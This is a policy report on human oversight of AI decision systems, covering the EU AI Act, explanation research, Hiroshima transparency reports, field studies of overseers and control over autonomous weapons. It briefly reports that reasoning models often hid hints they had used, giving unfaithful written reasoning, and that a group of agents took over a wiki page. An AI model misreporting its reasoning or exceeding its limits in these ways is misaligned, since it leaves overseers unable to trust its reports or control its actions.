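Two requirements in Article 14 vary by case. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...", and overseers must have the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) ties the second phrase to the findings of the provider's own risk management, so the provider is the first to judge how much oversight its product needs. A software company that failed to notice the problem with foreign certificates would probably also conclude that its tool needs little oversight.

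Providers can reasonably reply that somebody has to make the first assessment and that they know the product best. Authorities can check the assessment later, but by then firms may already have used the tool to reject thousands of people. The draft European standard could narrow the provider's discretion if the final version keeps its clauses on risk scenarios and reaction times.

Another disagreement concerns cost. A provider could argue that a small employer may do less, because EU lawyers ordinarily use proportionality to mean weighing the burden of a measure against its benefit. But the first phrase lists three factors, and cost is not among them. The better view is probably that cost can influence the choice between two measures that would both work, but cannot justify a measure that doesn't. The firm may choose between having recruiters read all the low-scoring applications and adding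 a feature that flags unfamiliar certificates, but it must do at least one of these, even if both are expensive.

Autonomy is an easier criterion to apply. A stop button adds little if the tool only ranks applicants and a recruiter must act before anything happens. It becomes essential once the tool sends rejections by itself, because the tool could reject hundreds of people before anyone looks at the totals.

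### Who answers when the overseer fails?

Suppose a recruiter accepts an AI tool's low scores for weeks and rejects 147 people with foreign certificates. The Act places duties on providers and deployers, so she is not liable under Article 14 or 26, although her employer might discipline her. Once the high-risk rules apply, authorities can fine a company that breaches its duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

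The software company will say that the recruiter could have overridden every score. This defence is good if the tool made the problem visible and the logistics firm ignored it, but much weaker if the tool showed only a number and a "reject" button, because Article 14 requires providers to anticipate over-reliance. The logistics firm is at fault if it gave the recruiter no training or no time, or if nobody monitored the results, so both companies can be in breach at once.

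The outcome of many of these disputes will depend on records, and ordinary logs may not be enough. A log might show that the recruiter opened an application at 10:42 and rejected it nine seconds later, but not whether the screen showed her that the tool had failed to recognise a certificate. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging rules without showing that effective oversight was possible. The software company would be wise to record what the recruiter could see at the time as well as what she clicked.

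A fine does not compensate the applicants. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the directive lets courts presume a product was defective when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system, but the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would do little for a rejected job applicant. The applicant would have to rely mainly on anti-discrimination and data protection law.

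## How do transparency duties support oversight?

Transparency duties give people the information they need to check an AI system or challenge its decisions. A recruiter who can't see that a hiring tool ignored a foreign certificate is unlikely to correct the score. But people must also be able to verify the information and have the power to act on it, and many transparency rules don't guarantee either.

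Different people also need different information. A caseworker deciding one benefits claim can't do much with a 60-page account of a developer's risk management, and a regulator investigating that developer learns little from the reasons one claim was refused.

### Instructions for the overseer

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". For the benefits software, these would cover:

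- what the software is for, how accurate it is and how the company tested it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it could threaten people's rights;
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people;
- the human oversight measures, including any features that help staff interpret the output;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

If the company knows that its software misreads gaps in employment records, it has to warn the benefits office in the instructions. If it never tested such records, it may have nothing to report, so the quality of the instructions depends on the company's testing. The office must also pass any warning on to its caseworkers, who may never see the instructions.

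Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". It does not clearly require the system to give a reason for each recommendation. Many providers will probably add explanations anyway, because they seem an obvious way to help an overseer.

### Do explanations help overseers find errors?

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation or with sources. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers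 when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Professionals can have the same difficulty. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from an AI model, sometimes with a picture highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it:

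| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and that difference could easily be due to chance. This gives little support to the idea that a heat map will alert a doctor to a faulty system. The study used written cases, though, and clinicians who work with the same tool for months might learn to recognise its mistakes.

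Other experiments have found a benefit from explanations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI system to find the way out of mazes. On hard mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the system also highlighted its route. On easy mazes, the explanation made little difference. The researchers reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that following a highlighted route through a hard maze takes much less effort than solving it.

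*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from earlier experiments. It argued that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the system's answer. For example, a highlighted route through a maze proves that there is an exit where the system says there is. But when a system highlights the part of an X-ray it focused on, a doctor still has to work out whether the diagnosis is correct.

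This account fits the results well, including the finding on sources, since readers can check a source themselves. Mazes and quizzes differ greatly from benefits law, but the idea gives the software company a practical goal. A caseworker who sees "insufficient employment history" on the screen has to go through the whole file to test that reason. If the screen instead shows "no employment found from 1 March to 31 August" next to the payslips for those months, she may see the mistake in a minute.

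Verification also matters because an explanation may not describe what the system did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked for cases where a model used the hint to choose its answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but a caseworker who reads a fluent justification still can't assume that it gives the real reason for a refusal.

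### Reasons for the person affected

Someone who doesn't know that software influenced a decision is unlikely to ask for a review of what it did. The AI Act therefore requires deployers of high-risk systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation after the decision.

The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so the woman with the gap in her employment record probably could not rely on Article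 86 before then.

Article 86 closes a gap in data protection law. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but only those covered by Article 22. If a caseworker was meaningfully involved, the woman may have no such right under the GDPR. Under Article 86, she could still ask what the software recommended and how much that affected the decision.

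She would ask the benefits office, which didn't build the software. If the company's instructions under Article 13 were vague, the office might not be able to answer her properly. Article 86 entitles her only to an explanation, so she would still need an appeal or another remedy to get the decision changed.

The EU's Court of Justice described a good explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 ruling on the GDPR. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the assessment, and the dispute went through several Austrian authorities and courts before it reached the Court of Justice.

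The court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that a company could describe how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

That kind of explanation would suit the benefits claimant. If the office told her that the software would have recommended granting her claim but for a six-month gap in 2025, she would know which payslips to send. But such explanations work best when one or two facts decide the outcome. If a system weighs hundreds of factors, the office could truthfully cite one change that would have reversed the result and omit the factor the claimant has most reason to dispute.

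Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The court ruled that a company which considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court handling the case, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. In the SCHUFA case, the credit agency had refused to disclose its factors and weights. Since the 2025 ruling, a company that refuses on trade secret grounds must let the authority or court examine its reasons.

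### Logs and incident reports for authorities

An authority that investigates a hiring tool after a complaint needs to reconstruct what happened months earlier. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help identify risks and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

Logging requirements are most specific for remote biometric identification. The logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. If two stewards confirmed that a football fan was on a banned list, an investigator could use the logs to find them and ask each how they had checked.

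For other systems, the Act is less precise about what the logs must contain. Providers and deployers must keep them for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise. If a hiring tool starts to undervalue foreign certificates in January, a firm that keeps logs for only six months and discovers the problem in October will have lost the evidence on applicants it rejected before April.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and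 normally no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These reporting deadlines depend on someone noticing the harm. People generally notice a death, but a gap in shortlisting rates can go unnoticed for months, and a company that never checks for one may not find anything to report.

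Transparency duties come closest to producing oversight when they require companies to report to authorities, because the authority that receives a report can also order a correction or have a product withdrawn. The authority still needs staff who can understand the report, and companies have to report truthfully.

### The Hiroshima reports

Buyers, journalists, researchers and legislators can use what a company publishes, even though the public can't order the company to do anything. The main international effort to get companies to publish is the reporting framework for the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, at the G7's request, to monitor how organisations apply the code.

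The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. It covers how an organisation identifies risks, manages them, reports publicly on its systems, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content, invests in safety research and contributes to social goals. Most answers are free text. The OECD estimated in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that completing it would take three to four hours.

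None of the 39 questions mentions human oversight, so a company could answer them all in full without explaining who can stop a system. The closest ones ask how an organisation builds risk management into its governance and how it tests whether a system is fit to leave development.

Some companies raised human oversight themselves. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists "inadequate human-in-the-loop processes or unclear escalation paths" as a source of risk. The same answer states that models with a "Critical" capability score need sufficient safeguards before OpenAI develops them further. This implies that someone can halt development, but the answer does not identify who.

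Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) does not mention human oversight. Most of its answers direct readers to the company's website, as in "Please see the 'Post-Deployment Monitoring' section of our Transparency Hub". The website may well contain more detail than a questionnaire could, but the company can change it at any time, so a reader who follows the link a year later may not find what Anthropic was reporting in April 2025.

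*How are AI developers managing risks?*, published by the OECD in September 2025, analysed the first 20 reports. In its summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD explained that companies selling to consumers tend to publish documents about their models, while those selling to businesses mostly disclose information through contracts. Several participants told the OECD that writing the report had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is some evidence that transparency can improve oversight inside a company, although these companies chose to take part and were describing their own experience.

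An outside review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), was more critical. It examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025 and surveyed 110 people who work on AI. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Most responses were "high-level and difficult to verify", and most organisations did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. Organisations described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results. The reviewers attributed this partly to the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation does something but not how.

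### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), it aimed to make reporting easier for smaller companies and to keep up with agentic AI. The new questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, is the first of the two to ask about human oversight:

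| | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Format** | Mostly free text | Tick boxes combined with free text |
| **Roles** | The same questions for everyone | Questions marked for model developers, application developers or deployers |
| **Approving a release** | How the organisation tests fitness for release | Also who has decision authority and which sign-offs they need |
| **Human oversight in use** | No question | One tick box, for agentic systems |
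| **Interrupting a system in use** | No question | One tick box on emergency controls, for agentic systems |
| **Human involvement in testing** | No question | One tick box on human-in-the-loop controls for higher-risk tests |

The question about approving a release is the biggest improvement, because organisations answering it have to describe who decides and on what evidence. The question on human oversight is much weaker. An organisation that develops or deploys agentic systems can tick "Human oversight or interruptibility mechanisms". The OECD's examples are approval requirements, escalation paths and interruption interfaces. A company could tick the box with only one of these or with all three, and the form has no question about how often anyone uses them.

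The box also appears only under agentic AI. If the benefits software only recommends refusals to a caseworker, its provider can complete the form without reporting whether anyone checks the recommendations. Tick boxes make reports easier to compare, as the reviewers wanted, but the answers to this one reveal very little.

Participation has grown, and by the end of November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 60 reports, 35 of them published since the start of October. The list included reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged to use version 2.0 but had not yet published a new report. The list contained nothing from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, so readers couldn't use it to compare all the companies that build frontier models.

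### Who checks the reports?

Before publishing a report, the OECD checks that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. It does not verify the substance of the report, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but someone would first have to discover the discrepancy.

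Companies may also have the least incentive to disclose what outsiders most need to know. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not disclosed that a group of its agents took control of a page on a German wiki. OpenAI's 2025 report had described the company's procedures for receiving incident reports from others, but readers could not have judged from it whether the company would be open about an incident of its own.

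The main argument for keeping the framework voluntary, made in an article published by the OECD, is that it can adapt faster. The article points to the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet. The framework did gain questions about agents within 16 months, while the EU's high-risk rules still lacked technical standards. But faster updates don't make the answers to the questions more reliable.

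Participants also strongly objected to ranking the reports because this could penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. The concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to a weakness would look worse than one that hides it. Yet outsiders can score companies without their consent. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a university index of AI developers, gives OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquired its training data. The score shows that a company can address a question and still tell readers almost nothing. OpenAI had published a description, but it listed only broad categories, such as public information and data from partners.

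Bogen and colleagues proposed a less confrontational remedy. Each report would state which parts had been independently audited, by whom, when, and with what findings. This would help readers tell audited claims from unaudited ones, and a company could admit a weakness without falling in a ranking. Smaller companies might struggle to pay for an audit, but they could still report that they had not had one.

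For the largest developers, public reporting is no longer purely voluntary. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public account of how it manages severe risks, to meet a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Voluntary reports remain useful where such laws don't apply, and for deployers and small companies that no frontier AI law covers. Large companies' reporting also has gaps. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, although the company regularly published accounts of how people had misused its models.

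### Secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. A rival could copy a scoring method, and a fraudster who knew which claims the benefits software flags could write one to avoid being flagged. A detailed description of a frontier model's safeguards could help an attacker get around them. The OECD tells organisations to leave confidential and proprietary data out of their Hiroshima reports.

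These reasons justify limiting who receives the information, but they are a poor argument for withholding it from everyone. In the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, the judges let an authority or court see the protected material and decide what the customer needs. A similar arrangement could work for security. A developer could publish that it tested its ability to interrupt an agent and how often the test failed, and share the details that an attacker could exploit only with the authorities. Version 2.0 already lists "protected information sharing" as one way to pass on the results of risk evaluations.

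Under this arrangement, the public has to trust an authority that may lack the expertise or the will to examine what it receives. Large buyers offer a second check. Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments could take Hiroshima reports into account when they buy AI systems. A benefits office could go further and refuse to sign a contract until the software company let the office's experts test the product on real employment records, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

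## Do human overseers catch the errors of AI systems?

Human overseers catch some of AI systems' errors, but they miss many others and overturn some correct outputs. Adding a human check can therefore leave an organisation with about as many wrong decisions as before. How well overseers do depends heavily on which cases they check, what information they have and how their employer treats them.

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that oversight works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Few of the 41 cite evidence that people can do what the policies require.

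### Green's case against oversight policies

Green argues that people mostly can't catch AI systems' errors. London police who used live facial recognition believed its matches were right three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States do override risk scores, but often to detain people the tool would have released. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. It is also odd to ask staff to spot the mistakes of an algorithm that their agency adopted because it predicts better than they do.

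Green also thinks the policies do harm, because they let agencies use tools that nobody would trust alone. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score has no use if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that a court that doubts a score's accuracy should keep it away from judges.

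Green proposes that before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency should explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show that the planned human oversight works. The agency would run experiments with laypeople and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring after the launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, much as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the council's approval for surveillance technology. Without evidence that the oversight works, Green would presume that the overseers are ineffective.

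Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces an output. His critique therefore applies to the caseworker who checks a benefits refusal, but not to the manager who watches the refusal rate or the regulator who inspects the developer. He also reads mixed evidence rather pessimistically. For example, he mentions but gives little weight to an evaluation that found staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child welfare tool's errors.

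### Who takes the blame

When oversight fails, the overseer is the easiest person to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. According to Green, all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

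*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later a front-page headline blamed "human error". The operators did make the accident worse, but the designers had given them misleading information and the managers had put off fixing a clogged filter for weeks.

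A benefits office could treat its caseworkers the same way, giving them four minutes a file and then disciplining the one who missed an employment record that the AI system had misread. The office would have someone to blame, but it would probably miss the next such error too.

### 1,411 recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. Each did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and then decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well, including "fair" models that ignored gender and nationality and "generic" models that used both and strongly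 favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked alone, a third got advice from a fair model, and a third got advice from a generic model. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't help much. Professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women. Those who used a fair model showed no such preference, and those who used a generic model discriminated against women.

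Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Despite their scepticism, the models' bias still influenced their choices. They also overrode the fair models partly to suit their own preferences, so some of the discrimination came from the overseers.

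The experiment may exaggerate the problem because the researchers paid professionals according to how well their chosen applicants performed, not for treating applicants fairly. An overseer whose job is to prevent discrimination might have been more careful. But in follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so the incentive may be similar to that of an ordinary workplace. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the work, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

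Researchers at the University of Washington found something similar when they asked people to pick three of five job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that one intervention reduced the bias by 13%.

### Fewer than one override in a hundred

Records from deployed systems show how overseers behave outside experiments. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that Polish clerks changed the category the algorithm had given a jobseeker in just under 1 in 100 cases.

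Heavy workloads and wary managers, rather than trust in the algorithm, kept the override rate low. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine clerks' reluctance to override the algorithm, and found that they also worked around it without openly correcting it. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), some clerks adjusted the category to what the jobseeker wanted, while many others treated the computer's answer as final.

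The override rate therefore understates how much clerks intervened. Clerks who work around the algorithm without overriding it may help the jobseeker, but they leave no record that it was wrong, so the ministry can't learn from the error. About a third of jobseekers were in the group that job centres could help least. The state audit office found that the scoring could discriminate, for instance against single mothers and people with disabilities.

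The human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used. The government then decided to scrap the system. This supports Green's preference for institutional oversight, because institutions stopped the system when the clerks could not, although it took them about four years.

A later study of the same system, *How context matters* (2025), found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped what clerks could do. Technology includes the information a system gives its overseers. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* describes how the Dutch authorities used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications for possible fraud. Officials checked the riskiest applications by hand, but a family's payments had stopped before the check,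 and nobody told the officials why the model had flagged the family.

In other settings, staff ignore a tool more than they follow it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of US caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones, but were unlikely to change a decision to match a score.

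### A judge who often disagreed

A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight works either, because the overseer may be overriding the wrong outputs. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is one of the few field studies that can show whether the overrides were right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 hearings in which the county's bail judge had to choose between releasing an arrested person on a signature and demanding cash bail. In a random half of the hearings, the judge saw the recommendation of a risk assessment tool based on age and criminal history.

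Mistakes are hard to measure here because nobody can observe how a person would have behaved under a decision the judge didn't make. But random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so the unknown share of people who would have behaved well after a signature release is the same in both. That share cancels out when researchers compare the judge's error rates with and without the tool. They could calculate only a range for the error rates of the tool alone.

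The judge's decisions differed from the tool's advice in 30% of cases when the judge did not see the advice, and in about 25% when the judge did. Where they differed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher. Seeing the advice made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. Had the tool decided alone, it would have made significantly more mistakes in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, often by requiring cash bail from people who posed no problem.

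The judge was therefore a real safeguard compared with full automation, but giving the judge the tool did not make the county's decisions more accurate. These results come from one county, and Green's examples show judges elsewhere erring towards detention. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the wider literature, concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how judges respond to them.

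### Where oversight helped

The clearest recent success comes from fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written for users. An AI system searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of matching verdicts. Several people recruited online also judged each sentence, and the researchers took the majority vote.

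| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

In the best arrangement, people handled only 280 of the sentences (15%), and wrong verdicts fell from about 236 to 167. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unaided people 71.3%. If people had instead replaced the AI's verdicts on 280 random sentences, they would have added about 20 errors on average, because they were less accurate than the AI across the whole set.

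The helpers relied too much on the AI when it showed them its verdict, reasoning and confidence, as participants in other experiments did when given explanations. When it showed them only search results and quotations, they used what was helpful and were not misled when the AI was wrong. But as people became more practised, this evidence stopped helping and other forms of assistance made them worse. An employer that tests its overseers only at launch could miss such a change.

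People here had several advantages that were missing in Poland. The researchers sent them the cases where they were likely to do better than the machine and gave them something to check its output against, and none of them had a supervisor who disliked overrides. In Dane County, the judge could also consider more than the record of past offences on which the tool relied, which may explain why disagreeing with the tool did no harm.

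It is unclear how far the fact-checking result applies to other settings. The answer to a benefits claim can seldom be found on the web, and few offices can pay five people to vote on each claim. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field more generally for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, which reveal little about how people oversee AI at work.

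### From 500 errors to 488

A simple calculation shows why targeting matters so much. The figures that follow are hypothetical. Suppose the benefits software makes *N* decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. Caseworkers check a share *r*, chosen at random. They detect and correct a wrong decision with probability *d*, and wrongly override a right one with probability *f*. The number of errors left is:

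*N*[*e*(1 − *rd*) + (1 − *e*)*rf*]

The part with *d* covers the software's errors that survive, and the part with *f* covers new errors that the caseworkers make.

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. If caseworkers check 20% of the files, they will see 100 of those errors and 1,900 correct decisions. If they catch half of the errors they see and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct decisions, they will fix 50 errors and add 38. The 2,000 checks will therefore reduce the number of errors by 12, from 500 to 488.

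The office could train its caseworkers to detect more errors, have them check every file, or choose better which files they check. In the targeted rows below, the 2,000 files that caseworkers check contain 60% of the software's errors.

| Arrangement | Files checked | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Random, *d* = 50% | 2,000 | 50 | 38 | 488 |
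| Random, *d* = 90% | 2,000 | 90 | 38 | 448 |
| Every file, *d* = 50% | 10,000 | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| Targeted, *d* = 50% | 2,000 | 150 | 34 | 384 |
| Targeted, *d* = 90% | 2,000 | 270 | 34 | 264 |

Mediocre caseworkers who check targeted files leave fewer errors than excellent caseworkers who check files at random. They also leave fewer errors than caseworkers who check every file, while doing a fifth of the work. The row for checking every file is optimistic because it uses the same detection rate despite five times the workload. If that rate fell to 30%, the office would end up with 540 errors, more than if nobody had checked.

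Targeting review at the files the software marks as doubtful can increase errors if the software assigns high confidence to its mistakes. If the doubtful files contain only 10% of its errors, caseworkers will correct 25 errors and add 39, leaving 514.

Random checks reduce errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With these figures, caseworkers must detect more than 38% of the errors they see. If the company improved the software until only 1% of its decisions were wrong, there would be far fewer errors to find and more right decisions to overturn. With the same 2% rate of wrongful overrides, even caseworkers who spotted every error would add more errors than they removed. At a detection rate of 50%, checks would reduce errors only if caseworkers overturned fewer than about one right decision in 200.

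An agency that took up Green's proposal would have to measure both how often caseworkers catch the software's errors and how often they reject its correct outputs. Planting errors, as the Global Privacy Assembly recommends, measures only the first rate, so a caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect score. To measure the second, the agency should also include files where it knows the software is right.

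The formula also counts all errors equally. Wrongly refusing a claimant who has no savings is much worse than overpaying someone by €20, and an office could reasonably accept more errors overall if that meant fewer wrongful refusals.

### Is catching errors the point?

Defenders of oversight can accept all of this and still want a person involved, for the sake of dignity, accountability and the ability to contest decisions. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention to fairness in the SCHUFA case and in a case on airline passenger data. The article's definition of fairness includes accountability and empathy as well as equal treatment.

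Contestability is the most practical of these reasons. Suppose the woman with the gap in her employment record spent those six months caring for her dying father. The software may have no field for that, but she can tell a caseworker, who can ask for proof and take the caregiving into account. Polish jobseekers had no right to challenge their category or ask for a person to intervene, so even a willing clerk might never have heard such an explanation.

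Green agrees that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics and context, and notes that people find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them. But he argues that people should normally make decisions that need this much discretion themselves, with an algorithm's help only where research shows that it improves their decisions. He also objects that a right to ask for human intervention leaves people whom a decision has already harmed to challenge it, and many of them don't know that they have the right.

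Elish argues that the appeal to accountability is weaker when the accountable person has no control. The claimant can complain about the caseworker whose name is at the bottom of the letter, but the letter doesn't identify the manager who set the daily target or the company that never tested the system on employment gaps.

The dignity argument for human oversight does not depend on how many errors overseers catch. A caseworker who reads a woman's file and listens to her has treated her with respect even if he misses the software's mistake. A clerk who clicks "accept" after nine seconds has neither checked the decision properly nor shown her respect. Oversight meant to protect dignity therefore requires much the same time, training and authority as oversight meant to catch errors.

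In the hypothetical office, human review also caused 38 people to receive a wrong decision. Some of them would have had their benefit approved if nobody had checked. The office could protect them by requiring a second caseworker, who has not seen the first one's verdict, to agree before anyone changes an approval to a refusal.

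## How much human control must there be over weapons?

No treaty sets how much human control there must be over weapons that choose their own targets. In September 2026 the 128 parties to a UN weapons convention accepted a text requiring people to keep some control over them. The parties still disagree on whether someone must know what a weapon will hit or whether a sound decision to launch it is enough. A strike can't be undone, whereas an official who wrongly refuses a benefit can pay it later.

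### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that hardly anyone would accept a machine that used force with no human control. But a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, without understanding the situation, isn't in control either. The word "meaningful" excludes such cases, much as data protection authorities don't count a caseworker clicking "accept" on every file as human oversight.

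Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the idea in more detail for Article 36 in 2016. Advocates' lists differ, but most include three things:

- **Knowledge.** The people who launch the weapon understand how it works, what will trigger it and what surrounds the target.
- **Limits on area and duration.** The weapon searches a small enough area, for a short enough time, that what they knew at launch is still true when it strikes.
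- **Intervention.** Someone can call off the attack in time.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, still used the term in its November appeal to governments, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

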